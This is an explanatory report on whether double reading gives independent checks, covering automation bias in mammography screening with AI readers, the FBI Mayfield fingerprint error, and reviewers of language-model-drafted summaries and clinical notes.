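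People relaxed much more in a busier task. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey published two experiments in which participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking the quality of chemicals. According to Cymek, second inspectors who could see the decisions of a highly reliable partner made far fewer checks and found fewer defects than people working alone. When the decisions were hidden, inspectors in both positions checked as much as people working alone. First inspectors did not check less even when they knew a partner would see their decisions, perhaps because they expected the partner to notice their mistakes.

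Despite this loafing, pairs found more defects than one person in both experiments, unlike some of the earlier Berlin pairs who monitored a plant simultaneously. A second inspector who saw the first one's answer still helped, but less than one who did not see it.

How carefully the second reader checks seems to depend a lot on how reliable the first reader is. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs that Cymek cites, people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In another study she cites, researchers told some inspectors that their partner was very experienced, but the partner found only 66% of the defects. These inspectors found as many defects as those who had heard nothing about their partner's experience, apparently because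 they could see the partner's mistakes.

When the second reader can see the first reader's answer, the better the first reader is, the less carefully the second is likely to look, and the fewer chances the second has to learn that the first can be wrong. A first reader who makes an error only once in several hundred cases will therefore have the least attentive second reader when it happens.

### Reasons to show the second reader the answer

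Speed is the most obvious advantage of unblinded reading. In Cymek's second experiment, second inspectors took about a fifth less time than first inspectors. Unblinded reading can also save arbitrators' time, because the two readers disagree less often. In the Scottish data, a pair with high agreement sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with low agreement. But some of that saving comes from skipping cases that need arbitration.

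Unblinded checking may also reduce false alarms. Cymek's second inspectors raised an average of 0.4 false alarms in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. Seeing a good partner's marks may have made them more cautious about adding their own. That caution would be a drawback if it also stopped them from marking real targets. Evidence from English radiologists also shows that false alarms can be harder to correct when a reader is unblinded.

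Some checks are impossible without the first answer. A co-pilot has to look at the dial to catch a wrongly dialled altitude, and a reviewer has to read someone's stated reasons to judge whether they support a conclusion. Even then, the second person can often form an expectation first. For example, a co-pilot can write down the clearance before looking at the dial, then compare the two.

Showing the first answer is also useful for training. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified radiologists could start as unblinded second readers, because they would learn from an experienced colleague's decisions. Cymek suggests something similar but would pair trainees with someone good but not perfect, so that the trainees discover that their own search matters. A department that does this should count the trainee's reading mainly as training, since it adds less to the chance of catching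 an error than an independent reading would.

A compromise is to have the second reader record a judgement before seeing the first reader's. The second reader can then look again at anything they missed, and the department has both independent answers on record, which it needs to measure the joint miss rate. This loses most of the time saved by unblinded reading, and it works only if the software enforces the order. The Scottish system hid the first opinion at first, yet junior readers still seem to have deferred to senior ones.

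### The Mayfield fingerprint

The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes an error that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) laboratory made in 2004 with checkers who knew the first examiner's conclusion. In March of that year, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI.

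Terry Green, a fingerprint supervisor, marked features of the print and ran it through an automated system that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The system returned lists of the most similar prints. Green decided that the fourth of 20 candidates on one list was a match and, as was usual, did not compare the rest. That candidate print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose name Green did not know at the time.

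The laboratory required a second examiner to verify every match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, had already looked at the prints on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. He assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, who confirmed the match. Wieners later agreed. Both men knew Green's conclusion when they examined the prints.

In May, federal authorities jailed Mayfield for two weeks. According to Cole, the government's affidavit said that Green considered the match "a 100% identification". Kenneth Moses, an outside expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers, agreed with the FBI. All four examiners were wrong. The print belonged to a man named Daoud.

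The FBI asked seven fingerprint experts to review the error. They concluded that knowing Green's answer had "tainted" the later examinations, and recommended that verifiers not be told the earlier conclusion. This is the usual lesson from the case, but the Inspector General's investigators, who had more time and evidence, were less sure. According to NIST, the US standards institute, they found no compelling evidence that the FBI's verification procedures had introduced bias.

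The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* puts more weight on how similar the prints were. As many as ten details in the Madrid print corresponded to details in Mayfield's, which is extremely rare for prints from different people. The automated search made such a coincidence more likely, because a system that searches millions of prints for the closest ones will find the true source if it is there, but also the wrong prints most likely to fool an examiner. One of the seven experts had investigated 25 to 30 mistaken identifications over 14 years, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

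Hiding Green's conclusion would not have removed this difficulty, because a blinded verifier would have compared the same two prints. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the search had selected an item that many examiners would get wrong. Moses's mistake seems to support this, but he knew what the FBI had concluded, and that may have influenced him. He later explained that his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he had found eight matching details.

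The investigators also found that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. The examiners had identified five details in the blurred Madrid print that were not on Daoud's finger, and the investigators thought nobody would have confidently identified them without first seeing Mayfield's print. None of the five was among the seven features Green had marked before the search. A verifier who didn't know Green's conclusion could have made the same mistake by looking at both prints together. To prevent it, the verifier would have had to mark the Madrid print before seeing Green's answer or the candidate the computer had found.

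Other people in the laboratory came close to catching the error. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult to finish in the time available. The other was concerned about an area that clearly didn't match, but returned the prints to Green and may have mentioned the concern only in passing. A third unit chief did what the laboratory called a peer review, which checked the format of Green's report but not whether he was right. The extra reviewers added little because the two examiners with doubts were not required to record an answer, and the unit chief had to sign without being required to examine the prints.

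The Spanish police made the strongest challenge. Green had prepared enlarged charts for them showing 15 details he thought the prints shared, but on 13 April they reported a negative result. Reviewers can therefore reject an answer they have already seen, perhaps more easily when they work for another organization. An English screening centre would have sent such a disagreement to arbitration. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General lists the FBI's failure to re-examine the print after the Spanish reply among the main causes of the error.

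## What happens to double reading when one reader is an algorithm

Many screening programmes are short of radiologists, and some software now reads mammograms about as accurately as a radiologist. An obvious way to save radiologists' time is to let the software do one of the two readings. Whether the software and the remaining radiologist still check each other depends largely on what the radiologist has seen before deciding.

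### Four places for the algorithm

A programme can fit an algorithm into double reading in four main ways, each with its own effect on independence.

| Arrangement | What a human reader has seen when deciding | How an error can get past everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading: the algorithm replaces one of two radiologists | Only the images | The cancer is hard for both the algorithm and the radiologist to find |
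| Algorithm first: one radiologist reads after the algorithm | The images and the algorithm's marks | The radiologist accepts a wrong answer, or searches less where there is no mark |
| Shared aid: two radiologists both use the algorithm | The images and the algorithm's marks | One wrong output misleads both radiologists |
| Late alert: the algorithm responds only after a radiologist has cleared the images | Only the images, then any alert | The radiologist relies on an alert that never comes |

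When a human and an algorithm read separately, neither can copy the other, just as when two human readers are blinded to each other. Their misses still aren't fully independent, because some cancers are hard for any reader to detect. A shared aid is the greatest threat to independence, even when a programme blinds the two readers to each other.

### Two readers with the same wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead a single reader. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. On the remaining mammograms, all three experience groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right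 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

If two readers see the same wrong suggestion but otherwise err independently, both would be wrong on about 64% of such mammograms if they are inexperienced (0.802 × 0.802) and about 30% if they are very experienced (0.545 × 0.545). With a correct suggestion, both would be wrong on only 3% or 4% at either level of experience. The true figures for wrong suggestions would probably be higher, because some wrong suggestions are more convincing than others, and by Eckhardt and Lee's formula this variation raises the rate at which both readers are wrong.

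These percentages show how badly a pair can do and are not forecasts for a real clinic, because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate of 30%. A reader can also misjudge how suspicious an image looks and still make the right decision about recall. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these readings with readings without AI, so some of the errors may have come from difficult images.

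A later experiment used a real product and included that comparison. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the software had missed the cancer in 14 cases. Readers' median sensitivity on cancers the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

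If two such readers missed cancers independently, both would miss about 8% of these cancers without the software and 37% with it. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the software had not marked them. That fits the weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look for contrary evidence. A second reader who had not seen the software's output would therefore have a good chance of helping.

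### A joint miss rate with and without the aid

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested complete double reading with and without a shared aid. They used mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Two radiologists read each woman's images separately, and two radiologists then discussed every case that either reader had flagged. At least six weeks later, they repeated the process with a commercial AI system's scores and marks shown to both readers and during the discussion.

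Without AI, both readers missed 61 of the 379 cancers (16%). With AI, both missed 84 (22%). The second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision in both rounds, but this did not protect the pair from the AI's influence on both of them. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 284 women with cancer when they used AI, compared with 307 when they did not. AI helped them find 16 additional cancers but led them to miss 39 that they recalled without it.

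With AI, the same readers also cleared more healthy women, recalling 53 of the 379, compared with 124 without it. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one six times. They were right in 111 of the 168 withdrawals, so following the AI usually improved their answer.

This makes the lost cancers hard to classify as automation bias. Half the women had cancer, and the readers had apparently noticed that cancer was common and begun flagging far more than in ordinary screening. The makers' AI score was calibrated to ordinary screening, where a radiologist has to clear nearly everyone, and using it moved the readers back towards that standard. The trade-off between 23 more missed cancers and 71 fewer false alarms would also be different in a real programme, where healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer. The AI round always came second, and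 only three radiologists took part. Still, the experiment shows that a shared aid can make a pair of readers miss more cancers while making their decisions more accurate overall.

### A second reader who follows the machine

A second reader might defer more to an algorithm than to a colleague, or less. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer (ten in both breasts). Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each did first readings. Four other radiologists then did second readings for all 220 women.

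For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether a woman's first reading came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. All first readings appeared as identical boxes around suspicious areas. The second reader could accept a box, dismiss it or add another. There was no arbitration, so the second reader's decision was final.

The researchers set the AI to find about as many cancers as the average first reader. It found 83.6% of cancers and the radiologists found 84.3%, but it wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with the radiologists' 15.5%. (In the paper's abstract, better figures are given as the AI's, but in the main text they are for the final decisions after a second reading.) Second readers disagreed with the AI on roughly 20% of breasts and with radiologists on 7%.

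Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first than when a radiologist did (80.8% compared with 85.0%), and sensitivity was also lower (85.2% compared with 90.7%). Weighted to match the cancer rate in ordinary screening, the results imply 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first. Both recall rates are several times higher than in real programmes, perhaps partly because readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

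The lower accuracy did not come from excessive trust in the AI. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a radiologist's. They attribute this mainly to second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms.

Part of that difference may come from the kind of false alarm rather than a more critical attitude toward the AI. The AI often drew boxes around large, harmless calcium deposits, and second readers rejected 63% of those false alarms but only 21% of the ones over harmless masses. If radiologists' false alarms were mostly of the harder kind, second readers would reject them less often no matter who had raised them. The second readers had also received a page on the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which many readers in practice may not get.

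The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. They dismissed none that a radiologist had marked. Judging by the published percentages, final decisions missed about 28 cancers with the AI first and 17 with a radiologist first, counting a cancer once for each second reader. Without the 13 dismissals, the two totals would be about equal. Unblinded second readers in Cooper's English data seemed reluctant to dismiss a colleague's suspicion of cancer, but the Strasbourg readers were apparently not reluctant to dismiss the AI's marks.

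Across all readings, first readers missed 52 cancers. Second readers caught 20 of these, or 38%, close to the third they caught in the Dutch programme. But the pairs also dismissed 13 cancers that first readers had flagged, which cut the net gain to seven. If either reader's suspicion had been enough for a recall, the pairs would have missed 32 cancers instead of 45, but with many more false alarms.

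Telling second readers the first reader's identity made them more likely to correct that reader's errors. They did so in 19.1% of readings when they knew the identity and 13.6% when they did not. The abstract attributes this to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the main text refers only to knowing the first reader's identity. Knowing that the first reader was a radiologist may therefore have contributed to the effect.

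The experiment compares deference to a machine with deference to a colleague. The second readers always saw the first reading, so the experiment can't show how many more missed cancers they would have found without any marks on the screen. Nearly 40% of the women had cancer, which probably made the readers more alert than in ordinary screening.

Experience may also affect how people read after an algorithm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When they had the AI, they were told to examine its marks first. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers were certain that nothing was wrong in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63%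 in both conditions. This is more encouraging than Dratsch's result for senior readers, but it comes from only three very experienced people and concerns only false alarms. The AI helped the inexperienced readers find every aneurysm, up from 69%, so the scans did not test what happens when the AI misses one.

### Replacing one of the two radiologists

Radiologists who don't see the algorithm's reading until arbitration can't copy it or dismiss it before then. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), an AI system used this way complemented two radiologists. All three separately read mammograms from 15,356 German women, and any of them could send a woman's images to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists first saw the AI's results.

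The programme found 115 cancers. The two radiologists had flagged 105 between them, the AI 102, and the average radiologist 88. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that one radiologist and the AI would together have flagged about 110. That pair would have missed about five, half as many as the two radiologists, although the difference could be due to chance.

The count probably overstates the AI's performance because it leaves out cancers that all three readers missed, so the AI found every counted cancer that both radiologists missed. Even so, the AI and the radiologists seemed to miss different cancers. The AI flagged 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while the average radiologist flagged seven. Of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the AI missed four and the average radiologist missed about two.

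The AI also made much more work for the consensus meeting. Adding it as a third reader raised the number of cases discussed from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. It found ten extra cancers and caused 139 extra false alarms. Replacing a radiologist with the AI would have led to 1,848 discussions and 704 recalls.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, tested replacing the second reader with AI on a larger scale. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more. Sossavi and colleagues report that the change halved the number of separate human readings but increased arbitration by 38%. Some of the checking therefore moved from the second reader to the arbitrators, and its value depends on how they treat cases that only the AI flagged.

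### Cases that only the algorithm flagged

The ScreenTrustCAD researchers later examined the consensus panels' decisions on the 54,991 women in their study. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the panels recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. They recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists and 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

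The results did not support the panels' doubts about the AI. For every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, panels recalled 142 and found about five cancers. They recalled only 46 of every 1,000 flagged by the AI alone, but found about ten cancers. Among recalled women, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

Perhaps the panels should have recalled more of the AI's cases, but the recall figures are not enough to establish this. A panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a high share of them, even if nearly all the cases it dismissed were harmless. To learn how many of the dismissed women had cancer, researchers would need to follow them and count later cancers at the places the AI had marked.

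The German results give some support to the panels' scepticism. In Lehnen's study, 861 cases went to the meeting because only the AI had flagged them. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%), and ten of those recalled, about 7%, had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled on the radiologists' flags. The two studies used different software and thresholds, so a panel that is too sceptical of one product could be about right on another.

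These meetings may put the algorithm at a disadvantage. In Germany, both original readers attend, so a radiologist can explain what looked wrong, while the software provides only a mark and a score. Fear of legal consequences may have the opposite effect. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim's study said it would compel them to follow up an AI finding they doubted, and panels with the same fear might recall too many of the cases the AI flagged.

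### Errors that never reach an arbitrator

Arbitrators, however good their judgment, see only the cases on which readers disagree. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, measured how this affects an algorithm's misses. They used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had separately judged each photograph for three diseases, without seeing the output of a commercial AI system.

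The researchers then combined the recorded answers to reconstruct double reading. The AI and one specialist gave the first two readings, and if they disagreed, a second specialist's answer decided. An AI miss was therefore corrected only if the first specialist had found the disease, which sent the photograph to arbitration, and the second specialist had found it too, which overruled the AI.

How often this worked depended on the disease. The AI missed 37 cases of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and the specialists corrected 17 to 20 of them, depending on which two took part. It missed 67 cases of age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, and they corrected only 2 to 20. The specialists disagreed with each other much more about macular degeneration, and one of them diagnosed it in 7.8% of photographs, compared with the agreed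 figure of 14.2%.

False alarms were easier to correct than missed cases. Specialists overruled 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms for macular degeneration and at least 90% for the other two diseases. A programme could therefore set its algorithm to flag more cases and rely on people to remove the false alarms, because it can't rely on them nearly as much to catch the cases the algorithm misses.

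Arbitration also sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. One pair of specialists diagnosed macular degeneration less often than any other pair, and when combined with the AI, they missed about 150 of the 949 cases. The AI alone missed only 67, so the specialists must have overruled it on at least 83 cases where it was right. With a different pair, the same AI and arbitration rule missed only about 47.

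No specialist in this study saw the AI's answer, so none could have shown automation bias. The shared misses came from cases that were hard for both people and software. Real arbitrators would usually see the earlier answers, which could lead them to defer to the AI or dismiss it. Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader record an answer before seeing anyone else's, and that programmes log any later change. The specialists' answers also helped define the correct diagnoses, which probably made the human readers look more accurate than they were.

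### Alerts after the decision

The largest test of late alerts is PRAIM, run in Germany's national screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. Two radiologists read each examination separately, and any that either found suspicious went to a consensus meeting.

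In PRAIM, radiologists could use ordinary software or an AI-supported viewer. The viewer's "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist had cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious. It showed the suspicious location and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The viewer also tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" before anyone read them, which gave radiologists early reassurance that cancer was absent.

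The safety net showed 2,233 alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and her co-authors say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening without it found 5.7. Recall rates were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000).

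This comparison needed a lot of adjustment because radiologists chose the viewer separately for each examination, often after seeing the AI's tag in their worklist. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had features that helped with difficult cases, and using the same viewer as colleagues made consensus meetings easier. The AI group therefore had a higher share of easy examinations, with 59.4% tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

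Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and changed their analysis to correct for the tag and for which radiologists did the reading. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Several checks supported the corrected result, including a test that found almost no effect where there should have been none. But the size of the benefit depends on the correction, which a randomized trial would not have needed.

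The radiologists' choices also make it harder to study automation bias with PRAIM. Someone who switched to ordinary software after seeing the list already knew that the AI had not tagged the remaining examinations as normal, so some control readings were not really unaided. In the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 152,970 women, and both used it for 107,769. Comparing the cancers missed by both radiologists in these two sets of women could show how much sharing an aid matters, but the main results combine them.

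The "normal" tag deserves more attention than the alert because it could encourage omission errors. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The shorter reading time could be sensible, since tagged images were probably easier. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000).

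One would expect this if the tag made radiologists less careful, but the numbers are small and the gap could be due to chance. Radiologists also sent about 5% of tagged examinations to consensus in both groups, and recalled slightly more of them in the AI group, which counts against the idea that they were less careful. Eisemann and her co-authors suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" usefully, by discouraging needless recalls. Cancers that appeared later among tagged women would be a better test, and the researchers planned to study later cancers after two to three years.

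The 204 extra cancers also don't prove that a late alert leaves the first judgement unaffected. Radiologists knew about the safety net and may have searched less carefully because of it, as people with a reliable partner sometimes do. The alert would make up for this whenever the AI flagged the cancer, so any harm would be confined to cancers that the AI also missed.

### The Swedish randomized trial

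MASAI randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, which avoided PRAIM's selection problem. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

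*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Most women in the AI group therefore had only one human reader. The extra detections could have been harmless cancers, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

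Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers set in advance, but does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

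This trial provides the strongest evidence in favour of replacing routine double reading with an AI-supported arrangement, as far as screening outcomes are concerned. One radiologist with AI for most women, and two for those at highest risk, did at least as well as two radiologists without AI. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Automation bias could still have been present in MASAI. The students in Skitka's study also did better overall with their monitoring aid, while missing far more of the events it failed to report. Radiologists in the AI group may have found many more of the cancers the software marked and fewer of those it did not, for a net gain. The totals combine these two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists with and without the software's output found the cancers it scored as low risk.

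MASAI also can't show how much the second radiologist contributed to high-risk examinations, because all of them had two readers in the AI group. Both readers used the same software and knew from the high score to look carefully. Low-scoring examinations had no such warning and only one reader, so if the software underestimated a cancer, finding it depended on a single radiologist who had seen a reassuring score.

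## Whether extra staff reviewers give language-model products independent scrutiny

Errors in a summary drafted by a language model are harder to catch than errors by software that reads mammograms. A radiologist who doubts the software can look again at the image, where any visible cancer would appear, but an officer who doubts the summary has to open the reports behind it. Two reviewers who read only the summary can both miss errors that only the reports would reveal.

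### How a draft differs from a scan

Suppose a headquarters receives 60 reports overnight and a language model condenses them into a one-page intelligence summary. According to the summary, an enemy brigade is preparing to withdraw. The model has left out two reports of bridging equipment moving towards the river, which suggest the brigade may be about to attack.

Anyone who starts from this draft will probably ask when the brigade will withdraw and by which road. Reviewers could correct both details without asking whether it is withdrawing at all. The false engine-fire warning also pushed pilots towards one explanation, but they knew which five other indicators to check it against.

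The summary also gives no sign of the two missing reports, since a fluent summary of 58 reports looks just like one of 60. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, makes the same point about medicine. Omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

A reviewer can check the number of vehicles in a summary against a report, but no report settles whether the brigade "will probably withdraw within two days". *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes, as a hypothesis, that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Accepting a forecast that no available information contradicts isn't automation bias by the usual definition. The forecast may still be wrong, and a second reviewer has no more information to test it against than the first.

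Someone who only reads a draft can miss even errors that are easy to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer caught none of these errors without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Because the reviewer was a language model and there were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, these rates may not hold for people. But last quarter's figure looks as plausible as this quarter's, which explains why the reviewer caught nothing without look-ups. For the same reason, adding readers who never open the source wouldn't help much.

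### 410 people and a shared set of suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions influence people who each make their own judgement. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to read excerpts from recorded community conversations and choose which labels applied. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A second set had 200 excerpts from Boston and 41 labels, on subjects such as housing and street violence.

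Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the excerpt, while three other groups also saw GPT-4's labels. One group saw them listed as "suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third received a form with the labels already highlighted. The researchers repeated the plain-list test with Llama 3.1's labels on the New York excerpts and with GPT-4's labels on the Boston ones.

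Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the New York excerpts. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the labels appeared.

| Agreement required | GPT-4's labels that people also chose, without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
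| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

People accepted Llama's labels less often, with a majority accepting 65% of them and all five people accepting 30%. Telling people that the labels came from AI seems to have made little difference, since acceptance stayed within the range in the table and people rated the labels about equally helpful either way.

People agreed unanimously most often when the form was pre-filled. With GPT-4's labels already highlighted, all five people unanimously chose 38% of them, nearly five times the rate without suggestions. A staff that sends reviewers a finished draft with an "approve" button is doing something similar.

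People took longer when they had suggestions to review. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without help, 66 with the pre-filled form and 78 or 79 with a list from GPT-4. Some of the extra time probably went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the control group wasn't asked. People with suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the control group, so they were apparently still reading the excerpts.

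The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Without them, the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data applied to four of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. With a plain list of suggestions from GPT-4, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common.

GPT-4 also scored much higher when Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key. On a scale from 0 to 1, where both missed and wrong labels lower the score, it averaged 0.47 against labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against labels people chose after seeing its suggestions. A headquarters would overrate its model in the same way if it judged the model by how often reviewers approved the drafts.

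The experiment can't show that people were wrong to follow the model. The labels were matters of judgement, and unaided annotators often disagreed with each other. Some annotators may have accepted a suggestion because it was a correct label they had overlooked. The annotators were also crowdworkers with no knowledge of the communities, and the researchers acknowledge that experts might resist the suggestions more. A staff officer should find it easier to reject a wrong grid reference than a doubtful label. But estimates also contain judgements more like these labels, such as what an enemy intends or how serious a threat is.

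### What agreement among reviewers is worth

Taking a vote does little to correct an influence that all the voters share, and may amplify it. If five people each independently choose a model's label 45% of the time, the majority will choose it about 41% of the time. If the model's suggestions raise each person's rate to 70%, the majority's rate will rise to about 84%. These figures are close to the experiment's results, so a moderate change in individuals could have produced the large change in the group. With a larger group, the 84% would be higher still.

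Agreement among reviewers who read the same draft is weak evidence that the draft is right. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and each reviewer passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. When one reviewer passes a claim, the chance it is false falls from 10% to 3.6%. When three independent reviewers pass it, the chance falls to 0.4%. But if all three find the same claims convincing because they read the same draft, the chance stays at 3.6%, and the commander can't tell from three signatures whether the reviews were independent.

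Schroeder and her co-authors similarly warn researchers, who often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable. Giving all the annotators the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are right.

People also find agreement persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. On two of the tasks, participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, for example 73.7% compared with 70.6% when predicting incomes, but five advisers brought no further improvement. Strong consensus among the advisers encouraged participants to rely on them too much, while a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Human colleagues might have a different effect, but the result suggests that a staff should pass a reviewer's dissent on to the commander instead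 of removing it from the final text.

Discussion may not protect a group from automation bias either. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals who had the same AI advice about whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their decisions were fairer by one measure. This is the closest comparison of several people with one, but the AI was a prediction model that gave a recommendation on each case, and the groups had no document to check.

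A field experiment in child protection is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) suggests that teamwork may have contributed to the success of an algorithm that supported the teams' decisions, but the researchers could not compare teams with individuals directly.

### How well people correct a model's draft

Much of the evidence on people editing model-written documents comes from hospitals, where language models already draft clinical notes. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 such notes. Reviewers found omissions in 18% of them and invented content in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Clinicians changed a median of 9% of the text, but that percentage alone doesn't show whether the drafts needed little work or clinicians checked them lightly.

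*For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces garbled words, which are probably easier to spot than a well-written sentence about something that never happened.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes both by hand and from a model's drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the invented detail, but the least experienced left it. Any two of the six would have included at least one who removed it. This suggests that a second reviewer could help, but the evidence is a single error.

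The omissions are harder to interpret. Of the 36 notes the physicians had written by hand, 21 left out the same items as the model. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It also suggests that many physicians would not have noticed that those items were missing from a draft, so a second physician might not have restored them either.

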